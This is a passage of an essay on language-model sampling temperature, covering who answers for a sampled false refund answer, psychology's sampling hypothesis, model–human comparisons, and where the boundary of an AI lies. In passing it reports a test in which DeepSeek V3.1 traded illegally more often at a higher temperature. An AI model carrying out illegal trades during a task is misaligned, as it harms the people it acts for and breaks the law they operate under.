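Suppose a customer asks how many days they have to return an order. The right answer is "30", and the only other candidate is "90". At a temperature of 1, the network gives "90" a probability of 0.1%. The operator wants livelier replies and raises the temperature to 2, which increases the probability of "90" to about 3%. Out of 100,000 customers who ask, roughly 3,000 now read a false statement, compared with 100 before.

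Changing one thing at a time shows what each part contributes:

| Change | Chance of "90" | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| None, at T = 2 | 3% | |
| Return the temperature to 1 | 0.1% | Operator |
| Double the network's logit gap between "30" and "90", at T = 2 | 0.1% | Developer |
| Use different random numbers, at T = 2 | 3%, for different customers | Nobody on purpose |

The network accounts for the content because it made "90" available rather than, say, "400", though it also put the odds at 999 to 1 in favour of the true answer. The setting accounts for nearly all of the increase, although the operator didn't choose it to affect this or any other particular statement. The random draw determined only who was affected.

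With the Gumbel-max method, the 3,000 cases can even be divided into those where the temperature setting made the difference and those where the customer would have read "90" anyway. The customer reads "90" if the noise added to "90" exceeds the noise added to "30" by more than the logit gap divided by the temperature. That threshold is about 6.9 at T = 1 and 3.45 at T = 2. A customer whose noise difference was 5 would have read "30" at the old temperature, while one whose difference was 8 would have read "90" at either temperature. The setting made the difference in about 29 in 30 of the false statements, and an operator who had saved the noise could identify the customers who received them.

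Lowering the temperature and widening the gap would each have prevented about 97% of the errors, so these figures can't be used to divide responsibility between them. Which one to treat as the cause depends on what people could reasonably expect. If the developer had recommended a temperature of 1, the operator departed from that advice, but if the developer had advertised 2 as safe for factual questions, the fault looks more like the developer's. The operator also had an easy precaution available, since a top-p of 0.95 would have removed "90" at either temperature.

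Experiments show that both the temperature setting and the model affect behavior. In the insider-trading test described earlier, DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally more often at temperature 0.6 than at 0 because of the setting. DeepSeek and Claude 4 Sonnet also behaved differently at the same temperature, which the setting can't explain.

A particular "90" is best described as a slip. That answer was in the network's distribution, but the system would hardly ever have given it at the old temperature, and even at the new one it gives the right answer 97% of the time. The 3% error rate, however, is fully attributable to the assistant as the shop has configured it. It makes little sense to blame the network if Keshet is right, and no sense to blame a random number. The operator may deserve blame, depending on whether they tested the new temperature or had reason to expect errors.

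Luck is also a poor excuse for the operator. Kane mentions a husband who hits a glass table in a rage and breaks it, then tells his wife that chance did it because it was undetermined whether the glass would break. The shop's position is a little better, because it wasn't trying to mislead anyone. It is more like a delivery firm that tells its drivers to go faster. The firm can expect more crashes, even though no one can say which van will crash. With 100,000 customers, the number who read "90" will rarely differ from its expected value by more than 150, so the shop can be almost certain that some customers will read it, even though each of them is unlucky.

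How the law would divide the cost depends on the country, the contract and what the shop promised. But a court could ask who set the temperature without deciding whether the assistant chose "90". Operators can't change the temperature of models such as Claude Fable 5.2, so the developer is answerable for both the network and the setting.

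## The theory that human minds sample, and how far the comparison holds

Some psychologists think that human judgements, like a language model's replies, depend on random draws. In people the draws would happen inside the mind, whereas the random number that settles a refund reply comes from outside the network, which can make the whole sampler look external to the AI. On the psychologists' sampling hypothesis, people judge how likely something is by bringing a few cases to mind, not by calculating probabilities. Someone asked whether it will rain might think of five similar days, remember that four were wet, and feel fairly sure that it will. The cases can come from memory or from mental simulation, according to *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain*.

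The theory appeals partly because exact calculation is hopeless for everyday problems. Vul, Goodman and colleagues note in *One and Done?* (2014) that six variables can be linked by cause and effect in more than three million ways. A brain couldn't check them all, but it could consider one or two of the likelier ones.

### Two guesses from one person

In 2008 the psychologists Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. On average, the mean of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. Another group made their second guesses three weeks later and gained more from averaging. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the study with a preregistered plan in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014). According to a McGraw Hill teaching exercise based on this replication, the average was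 again more accurate than either the first guess or the second.

The arithmetic helps to show what this means. Suppose every guess has a fixed error b, which the person makes each time, and a random error with variance s². If the random errors in two guesses have a correlation of r, the expected squared errors are:

one guess: b² + s²

average of two: b² + s²(1 + r)/2

Averaging helps only if r is below 1, so a person's second guess must contain something new. A delay probably lowers r because people forget their first answer. Azarov, Sanborn and colleagues (2025) also got more accurate averages by making one person's estimates less dependent on each other (*Reducing the Sampling Dependency Between Visual Numerosity Estimates Improves Aggregated Estimation Accuracy*). But averaging more guesses from the same person doesn't remove b. In a task described in Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise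 (And One's A Crowd)*, averaging more and more guesses from one person seemed to leave about half of the original error, while averaging across different people removed nearly all of it.

Averaging a person's own estimates doesn't always make them more accurate. In *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd*, people made one of their estimates from another person's perspective. Averaging helped 93 of 150 participants in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another. A second guess also need not be a random draw, since someone asked for a different answer can look for one deliberately.

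### Why one sample may be enough

Other evidence comes from how answers vary across people. Participants in one study predicted a cake's total baking time, given that it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The middle answer was close to the best prediction from real baking times. Individual answers varied about as much as the baking times that were still possible, as if each person had thought of one or two cakes.

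In a study of more than 100 people who learned to sort objects into two groups, the average answers matched those of an ideal reasoner who weighs every possible sorting rule. But each person seemed to pick one or a few rules and apply them to all seven test objects. The more probable a rule was, the more people picked it.

Vul and colleagues then asked whether using so few samples is a mistake. In their simplest case, a person choosing between two options draws some samples and goes with the majority. The table applies their assumptions to an invented example in which drawing a sample takes one second and acting takes five. A right choice earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and every level of difficulty is equally common.

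| Samples per choice | Right choices | Choices per minute | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 70% | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 71% | 6 | 2.6 |

Unlimited samples would raise accuracy only to 75%, so the first sample provides most of the benefit. Vul and colleagues found that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as drawing a sample. If mistakes carry no penalty and acting takes less than twice as long as drawing a sample, it is better to guess without sampling.

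This shows that sampling once can be sensible, but not that people do it. Their answers might instead vary because they know different things. If each person remembers only two cakes and calculates perfectly from those, answers will still vary across the group, even though nobody's reasoning is random. The psychologists Mozer, Pashler and Homaei argued that a theory needing only two samples per person is a different theory from one in which people reason with full probabilities.

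Variation within one person is harder to explain this way. Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* discusses older experiments in which people answered the same question inconsistently, without noticing, when many other questions came in between. Perception also varies without any new information. When each eye sees a different picture, people usually see one for a while and then the other, and a sampling model can reproduce the typical timing of the switches.

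### Biases from few or related samples

The hypothesis might also explain why people who predict baking times well make basic mistakes about probability. Sanborn (2025), in the lecture *Bayesian Brains Without Probabilities*, suggests that minds may not represent or calculate probabilities at all. Samples follow the laws of probability only in the long run, and people draw few of them, so their judgments can break those laws.

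One such mistake is the conjunction fallacy, judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Suppose a person's mental model has a stove in 30% of rooms and both a stove and a sink in 25%. If the person imagines five rooms to estimate how often there is a stove, and another five to estimate how often there are both, the second estimate will be higher about 29% of the time. Using the same five rooms for both estimates would prevent the mistake.

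But chance alone can't make people judge the narrower description more likely over half the time. In a classic experiment, people judged that English words are much more likely to end in "ing" than to have "n" as their second-to-last letter, although every "ing" word has "n" in that position. The usual explanation is that "ing" words come to mind more easily, so the samples are biased as well as few.

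Samples can also depend on where the search begins. People who saw a roulette wheel stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25% for the percentage of United Nations members that are African, and those who saw it stop at 65 gave 45%. The results of many computer sampling methods also depend on the starting point when the methods are stopped early, because each sample is a small change to the one before.

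A rival theory holds that people misread some remembered cases at random when they count them. If they misread a tenth, their average estimate for an event with a true frequency of 90% is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If they instead misread nothing, draw eight samples, and add two imaginary cases as a precaution against small samples, one for the event and one against it, their average estimate is (7.2 + 1)/10, which is also 82%.

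Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) proposed the Bayesian sampler, a theory of this second kind. The two theories make the same average predictions for simple events and for combinations joined by "and" or "or", but differ for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain given a cloudy morning. In two experiments, the Bayesian sampler predicted people's average judgements better. Which theory better predicted individual answers depended on how many samples the researchers assumed. Powell (2023), in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, notes that in both theories, people's biased answers come from underlying probabilistic beliefs.

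Some researchers explain the conjunction fallacy without samples, using mathematics borrowed from quantum theory in which considering one question changes the answer to the next. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) concedes that fitting the fallacy does little to constrain such a model. Bowers and Davis similarly argue, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, that researchers across the whole tradition to which the sampling hypothesis belongs can adjust a model's assumptions until it fits almost any result. Sampling models make this problem worse because researchers can also choose how many samples people draw and how closely related those samples are.

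### Icard on probability as a tendency to sample

Icard, a philosopher, goes further and proposes that a person's subjective probability for something can simply be their mental model's tendency to produce it. If your model of a room with a window and a lamp would generate a chair 81% of the time, then your probability for a chair is 0.81, even if you never thought of a number.

Icard illustrates this with a small artificial network that has one unit each for a chair, lamp, window, stove and sink. Connections are positive between objects that usually go together and negative between objects that don't. Each unit switches on or off at random, with odds that depend on the other units. Running the network produces imaginary rooms. A stove appears in 30% of them, but in 56% when the sink unit is held on. The network doesn't store these percentages, but its few connections determine the answers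 to 80 different questions of this kind.

On this view, a probability is a tendency of an internal process, whereas the accounts of belief discussed earlier treat it as a stored number or a tendency in outward behaviour. Icard counts the process's tendencies as the person's probabilities only if they reflect how likely things look to the person, respond to evidence, and help to guide action.

Some imaginings fail this test. A hiker who keeps picturing a snake reciting Shakespeare doesn't expect it to. Dangerous outcomes are a harder case. In one model, people who sampled outcomes at realistic frequencies would need 700 million samples to have an even chance of imagining a disaster before texting at the wheel, so the mind samples extreme outcomes far more often than they occur. Icard tentatively accepts that these inflated rates are the person's probabilities, at least for unconscious judgement.

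Sampling also can't explain every guess. If a die has five red sides and one green, nearly everyone bets on red, but someone who imagined a single roll would bet on green one time in six. Someone who imagined three rolls and chose the majority color would still bet on green about one time in 14 (Icard says one in 54, which seems to be a slip). Icard therefore limits the hypothesis to moderately difficult problems for which people have a good intuitive model.

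### Temperature as a trait of a person

Psychologists also use the softmax formula to describe human choices. Under a rule that Luce published in 1959, the chance of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. If an option's strength is exp(v/T), where v is its value to the person, Luce's rule becomes the formula that language models use, with values in place of logits.

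Here researchers estimate the temperature by watching someone choose many times and finding the temperature that makes those choices most probable. If tea is worth 2 to someone and coffee 0, choosing tea 88% of the time gives a temperature of 1, and choosing it 73% of the time gives 2. Researchers may interpret a high temperature as noise in the decision or as exploration, where the person sometimes tries a less promising option to learn more about it.

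Estimating a person's temperature requires knowing how much they value each option. Someone who picks tea 73% of the time might have a temperature of 2, or a temperature of 1 and a preference for tea that is half as strong. The same ambiguity lets an engineer fold a temperature into a network's last layer. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by using options with known payoffs, such as sums of money, but they still have to assume how much the money matters to the person.

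The person's mind may also not use a temperature at all. Suppose someone's mental model assigns two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and they draw three samples and choose the majority answer. They will pick the likelier answer 78% of the time. A researcher would fit a temperature of about 0.66 to these choices, although the person only took the majority of three samples. Icard prefers this kind of explanation because a brain that applied softmax would first need exact probabilities. Luce offered the rule as a description of choices, not of what the mind computes.

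Even so, a fitted temperature describes the person, and things outside the person could change it. If a drug made someone's choices more erratic, the fitted temperature would rise, but nobody would conclude that an external device had been making the person's decisions all along. A doctor who controlled the dose would control the temperature in much the same sense as an operator does.

### Models and people on the same tests

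Recent comparisons mostly find no consistent similarity between the mistakes and variety of language models and those of people, although some similarity might be expected if both sample. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, cites research in which 58.5% of human judgements and 18.8% of GPT-5's violated the conjunction rule.

Such figures can depend heavily on which version of a problem the researchers use. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev answered the original version of a conjunction problem correctly all 500 times and an edited version wrongly all 500 times. A few unlucky samples wouldn't produce an error that occurs every time.

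*Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Jev further and found one human-like pattern: its probabilities for two alternatives were more consistent with each other than its probabilities for three. People's probabilities for three alternatives, exactly one of which must be true, typically add up to more than 1, but those of another model, Qwen3.8-27B, added up to only 0.71 on average.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven AI models, not people, and separated random errors from persistent ones. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability that a source is careful, and says a claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 50% if not. It should then give the claim a probability of 74%. Potash asked for each number in a separate request and repeated some questions in three wordings. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the one implied by their other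 answers by less than 2 percentage points on average. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger gaps, equal in size. GLM's errors mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would help, while Gemini's tended to persist.

Persistent errors of this sort seem to come from the networks rather than from the samplers or their temperature settings. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on three tasks that involved looking for connections. All seven saw more illusory patterns than people did in one task at every temperature, and most did in the other two.

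Models usually vary less than people. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared the first words that came up in response to a cue, using a score for variety:

| Respondents | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 14.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama | 6.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 100 people | 38.4 | (no setting) |

The human score comes from 100 different people, so a model that scores lower isn't necessarily less varied than one person. Qwen behaved like a single respondent who always gave the most common associations. The same caution applies to *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), in which reasoning models' judgments of 210 everyday inferences varied less than those of the 25 or more people who judged each one.

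Raising the temperature can make a model's answers vary as much as people's do without reproducing the structure of that variation. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), the average and spread of GPT's survey answers were more human at a temperature of 1.5, but the correlations between its expectations for different future dates were more human at 0. A person who expects high inflation next year tends to expect it later too, and independent random draws don't create that consistency.

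People also seem better than models at being unpredictable on purpose. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested both in games where players chose without communicating. Some games rewarded players for making different choices, and others for making the same one. People did better than models when they had to differ, even when the models ran at their highest permitted temperatures. Models did better when players had to agree.

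### Where the comparison breaks down

A person who samples a baking time draws a possible state of the world, whereas a language model's sampler draws a piece of text. The two processes are most alike when the sampled text determines what follows. In the sorting experiment, a person picked one rule and applied it to seven objects. A model that happens to start writing about the exception for faulty goods will usually reason from it for the rest of the reply. An operator who sends a question several times and takes the majority answer follows the procedure in Vul and colleagues' calculation, although the operator's software counts the answers.

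Human guesses and model samples differ in how they depend on each other. One person's guesses influence each other for days or weeks, while separate requests to a model are independent as long as their random numbers are independent. Within a single reply, however, each token depends on the earlier ones, so Jhang warns against treating five estimates in one reply as a human "crowd within". In those tests, asking for more estimates and for weights on them tended to increase errors on probability problems with known answers.

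People can adjust how much they sample. Vul and colleagues found that, across decades of experiments, behaviour at higher stakes looked like the result of more samples. An ordinary sampler uses the same temperature for a question about a refund as for one about a fatal dose. AutoDeco and similar systems do adjust the temperature, but they do so because somebody trained them to.

The source of the temperature differs too. Researchers use a person's temperature to summarise a process they can't observe directly, and that process may contain no such number. A language model's temperature is a number in the calculation, and an operator may have typed it in. It is therefore more certain that a model's temperature helps produce the reply, but it is also much easier to remove. A person still has some level of variability after the drug wears off, whereas a network without its sampler produces no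 choices.

Finally, the brain's processes develop together, with noise in its neurons from the start, whereas an operator can quickly attach a new sampler to a trained network. Reinforcement learning narrows this difference because it adjusts the weights based on replies that a particular sampler produced, but the sampler usually doesn't change in response.

Someone who regards the sampler as external to the AI can cite several of these differences, including who sets it and how easily it can be removed. Its randomness isn't a reason to regard it as external, because if the sampling hypothesis is even partly right, people make decisions with the help of random draws that are part of their own minds.

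## Where accounts of what an AI is place the sampler

If the sampler can be part of the AI despite its randomness, we need another way to decide where the AI ends. Philosophers have begun to argue about that boundary, mostly because they want to know which thing, if any, has beliefs or could be harmed. Few mention temperature, so readers often have to infer where the sampler belongs in their accounts.

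### The network alone

The main argument for the network-only view is that the weights hold what the system has learned, and they stay the same when an operator changes a setting. A refund assistant's weights hold the same knowledge of English, arithmetic and consumer law at a temperature of 0.3 as at 1.2. A lost sampler could be rewritten in a few lines of code, while replacing the weights would take a long and expensive training run.

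Murray Shanahan, co-author of the elephant experiment described earlier, gives the narrowest definition. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) states that, strictly speaking, a large language model is only its architecture and trained parameters. But Shanahan doesn't think that people talk to this "bare-bones" model. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) explains that the model does nothing until somebody embeds it in a larger system. Because it is completely passive, it makes sense to speak of the knowledge encoded in it, but not of its beliefs. A conversational agent also needs an inner loop that repeatedly samples words and an outer loop that alternates between the user and the agent. On this account, the sampler is outside the language model but inside the agent.

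A defender can reply that a running network does a lot before the sampler picks a token. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A pattern of activity that stood for "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before Claude wrote the next line, and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The network can also form such states with no sampler running. When a conversation moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the network's internal states by running it over the whole transcript, without sampling anything.

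This reply weakens the objection that a network only yields scores, but another objection remains. Every token the sampler picks goes back into the network as input. Since the same weights and transcript produce almost the same internal states, the sampler's picks determine which states the network will be in later. The defender can answer that the customer's words are also input, and nobody counts the customer as part of the AI.

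An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that the network processes the user's messages and its own replies differently. They used Qwen 3 32B and a conversation that gradually leads the model to describe itself as conscious. They tracked a direction in its activations that measures how close it is to its usual helpful character. When they held the activations near that character while the model was writing, the readings during the user's messages hardly changed. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the network uses this direction to represent the user while it reads the user's text. The result comes from one model and one conversation. It also doesn't show that the network distinguishes tokens the sampler picked from other text in the assistant's turn, since an operator can write text there and the network would presumably process it as its own reply.

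### The network with its sampler

On the network-plus-sampler view, only the network and sampler together have a definite way of behaving. The refund assistant refuses more often at a higher temperature and never with greedy decoding, so the weights alone don't determine how often it refuses. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so the same weights at two temperatures give two policies.

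The clearest published support for counting the sampler as part of the AI comes from *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which compares a language model to a simulator that can play many characters. The paper defines the simulator as the base model combined with token-by-token sampling and a suitable user interface. It describes a tree of possible continuations branching from the latest token. Sampling follows one path through the tree, and a user who presses "regenerate" goes back to a fork and may take another.

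They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the model has to think of an object. A person would pick one and stick to it, but the model only produces answers that fit the earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits.

This demonstration depends on the sampler. With greedy decoding, regenerating would normally name the same object every time, so the object would seem to have been fixed from the start, even though nothing in the network had fixed it. A player could still discover this by asking for the object after five questions, then rewinding to before that request, continuing the game and asking again after ten. Greedy decoding can therefore hide the branches from a test that relies on regenerating, without changing the network.

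Shanahan and colleagues treat the sampler as part of the simulator, not part of the character the user seems to meet. They also deny that the simulator has beliefs or goals of its own. Someone who thinks the character is the AI could therefore accept their definition and still regard the sampler as something that helps produce the AI without being part of it.

*Stochastic CHAOS*, the 2026 paper that objects to making identical text a goal, might seem to defend this view too, because it treats variation as central to what a model is. Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model is a distribution over replies, not a fixed function, so a single fixed output per prompt hides its important properties.

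A fixed output can hide what the system is only if the system is something other than the combination of network and sampler that produces it. On the network-plus-sampler view, an operator who uses greedy decoding runs a system that always gives its top answer, and the reply hides nothing about how that system behaves. Joshi and colleagues write the distribution as a function of the weights and call sampling a design choice that deterministic decoding can turn off. They don't address which part is the AI, but their argument fits the network-only view better. They report that tests with one deterministic run underestimate rare dangerous replies, which matters on either view to anyone whose product will sample.

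The usual objection to the network-plus-sampler view is that every change of temperature would create a new AI. Herbold and Lemmerich seem to accept this when they remark that a new temperature means a different language model. The result would be strange, because AutoDeco changes the temperature at nearly every token, so a single reply would come from hundreds of AIs.

A defender can reply that one thing can pass through different states. A tired person chooses words less carefully but doesn't become someone else. Even very large changes needn't end a person. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain. People normally regard him as the same person before and after. Beckmann and Butlin also describe a proposal by the philosophers Goldstein and Lederman, who look for the entity that people can best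 predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it, without dividing the system too finely. By that standard, an operator who wants to predict insider trading by DeepSeek V3.1 has to know its temperature, but gains nothing by treating it as eleven traders rather than one trader in eleven conditions.

The reply also gives some support to the network-only view. If the same AI persists from one temperature to another, something must stay the same, and the obvious candidate is the network. A supporter of that view can then say that temperature is only a condition the network runs under. The best answer is probably that the AI is the network with some sampler or other, just as a living person always has some level of alertness but needn't have any particular one. This answer gives up the claim that exact settings define the AI, but keeps the claim that weights in a file are not yet an AI.

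### The whole product

Customers use a complete product, such as a shop's assistant with its own instructions, tools, filters and name, rather than a network and sampler alone. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists decoding policies among the things that shape how such products behave, along with the surrounding software, tools, document retrieval and external memory. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that a reply is never just the product of a language model, because interfaces, instructions and the context of use also organise the conversation. Its list doesn't mention sampling, though the same reasoning seems to cover it.

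In the experiments described earlier, rewording the task or scenario could change a model's answers more than most temperature changes did. So it would be odd to count the temperature as part of the AI because it affects replies, but not count the prompt.

Neither paper quite says that the AI is the product, and it would take an argument to show that whatever shapes the AI's replies is part of the AI. A manager's instructions shape what an employee says without becoming part of the employee. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* also holds that nobody can deduce the course of a conversation from the model alone or from the user alone. So if everything that shapes the replies were part of the AI, the user would be part of it too.

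A more serious objection is that the whole-deployment view turns the operator's decisions into the AI's. Suppose a shop's form accepts only "no" from the network. On this view the AI has refused every customer, and the shop can tell them that the AI decided. A defender can fairly reply that a company's decisions are also its directors' decisions, and that calling the refusal the product's doesn't excuse whoever designed the form. But anyone who wants to know whose decision it was still has to look inside the product and separate the form from the network. The view describes well what the customer dealt with, but it is much less useful for working out who should answer for the result.

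### Accounts that follow the conversation

Several philosophers draw the boundary around a conversation, which doesn't match any of the three views. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin summarise the reasons against choosing the model itself: it is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation though its instances do, and it behaves too differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation can move between servers and one server handles many conversations.

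Chalmers settles on what he calls a thread. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his definition of a thread as a series of running instances, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. A thread can survive a switch to another model mid-conversation, as when a product routes a hard question to a reasoning model.

Chalmers doesn't define any of his candidates by a sampler, so we have to infer where it belongs. He requires that the thing we talk to actually produce the replies, which suggests that some sampler is part of the thread. But if a thread can survive a change of model, it can surely survive a change of temperature. His view therefore supports the reply about states, though his thread can also outlast the network.

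Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that a new model brings a new mind, because it can't use the old one's stored internal states and has to build its own from the transcript. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might lose the old one's plan to end the line on "rabbit" and write "grew into a lifelong habit" instead. Their paper mentions sampling only as the step that generates text. By their reasoning, a new temperature shouldn't bring a new mind, since it leaves the stored states untouched. In another of their tests, editing those states was enough to change how Qwen described itself, without the sampler playing any part. Asked who it was, Qwen answered "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and "language model" all ten times after it.

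Congdon thinks it obvious that we talk to a combination of weights, context and "inference algorithm", which presumably includes the sampler. He also doubts that threads have much unity. In principle, a program could alternate between two companies' models at every token, and he expects the reply would still be coherent, though he hasn't tried it.

In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) lists what a model's "I" might refer to, including the abstract model, the running process and a single conversation. Shanahan describes the self of a single conversation as a transcript plus a program, and identifies the program with the weights and architecture. The paper doesn't mention the sampler, which Shanahan's 2023 account included in the simulator. This may just be a simplification, since Shanahan wrote in 2024 that such a program needs a sampling loop to do anything.

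Shanahan then returns to the branching tree and imagines a self spread over all the conversations that might follow. If such a self existed, temperature would have to be part of it, because temperature helps determine how probable each branch is. But on Shanahan's account, "I" can refer to the model in one sentence and to the conversation in another, and it is a mistake to look for one correct referent.

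### Three tests for a temperature setting

Even if people use "the AI" in several senses, three tests help determine whether a particular setting belongs to a particular system, although none is decisive.

**Would sampling count as the system's own work if it happened inside the network?** This test adapts the parity principle, which Clark and Chalmers proposed in 1998. They argue that if something outside the head does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the thinking. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps addresses in a notebook he always carries. They say Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up, just as someone with a good memory believes it before recalling it.

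Under Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, an external process counts as part of the mind if we would count it as such were it in the head. A temperature of 2 passes this test because it has the same effect as halving the weights in the last layer. But a permanent ban on the word "deny" passes for the same reason, so the operator's rules would count as part of the AI along with the temperature. Otto, the man with memory loss in Clark and Chalmers's example, wrote his own notebook, and we would judge the case differently if a shop had filled it in for him. Comșa and Shanahan, who treat temperature as internal to the model, cite Clark and Chalmers when they concede that the line between internal and external is blurry even in humans.

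One test is whether training shaped the setting and the weights together. Unlike the parity principle, this test depends on where the setting came from. Reinforcement learning at one temperature fits the weights to that temperature, but a value that an operator picks later played no part in training. A system that learns its temperature and weights together passes most clearly, because each adapts to the other.

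**Does it stay the same over the conversation?** We expect a trait to last longer than one sentence. A setting that changes during the conversation isn't excluded, since moods also change, but it is more like a passing state. In AutoDeco, the temperature changes but the rule that chooses it stays the same, so the rule is the better candidate for a trait.

The answers differ between the two kinds of system that operators now use:

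| Test | Reasoning model with settings the developer fixes | Open-weight model with a temperature the operator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Same work inside the network | Yes | Yes |
| Shaped together with the weights | Probably | Usually not |
| Same throughout the conversation | Yes | Only if the operator leaves it alone |

The network-plus-sampler view describes the reasoning model reasonably well, because its weights were probably trained with a sampler close to the one now in use, and every token of every conversation goes through that sampler. For the open-weight model, it is more natural to call the temperature a condition that the operator imposes on the network, especially if the operator changes it between replies.

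The way an open-weight model is used can also move it from one column towards the other. A shop that always runs the model at the temperature used in training has a system much like one with a fixed temperature, even though the shop could change the value. Another shop might run the same model at 0.2 for refunds and 1.3 for slogans. The temperature could then be part of the AI in the first shop but not in the second, just as Otto's notebook would stop being part of his memory if he left it in a drawer.

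The second test distinguishes the cases best, because many things that nobody would count as part of the AI, such as a limit on reply length, also stay the same throughout a conversation. But it is hard for outsiders to apply, because a recommended temperature isn't necessarily the one used in training. If developers published the temperature and top-p they used in reinforcement learning, the table could give a yes or no for each model instead of "probably".
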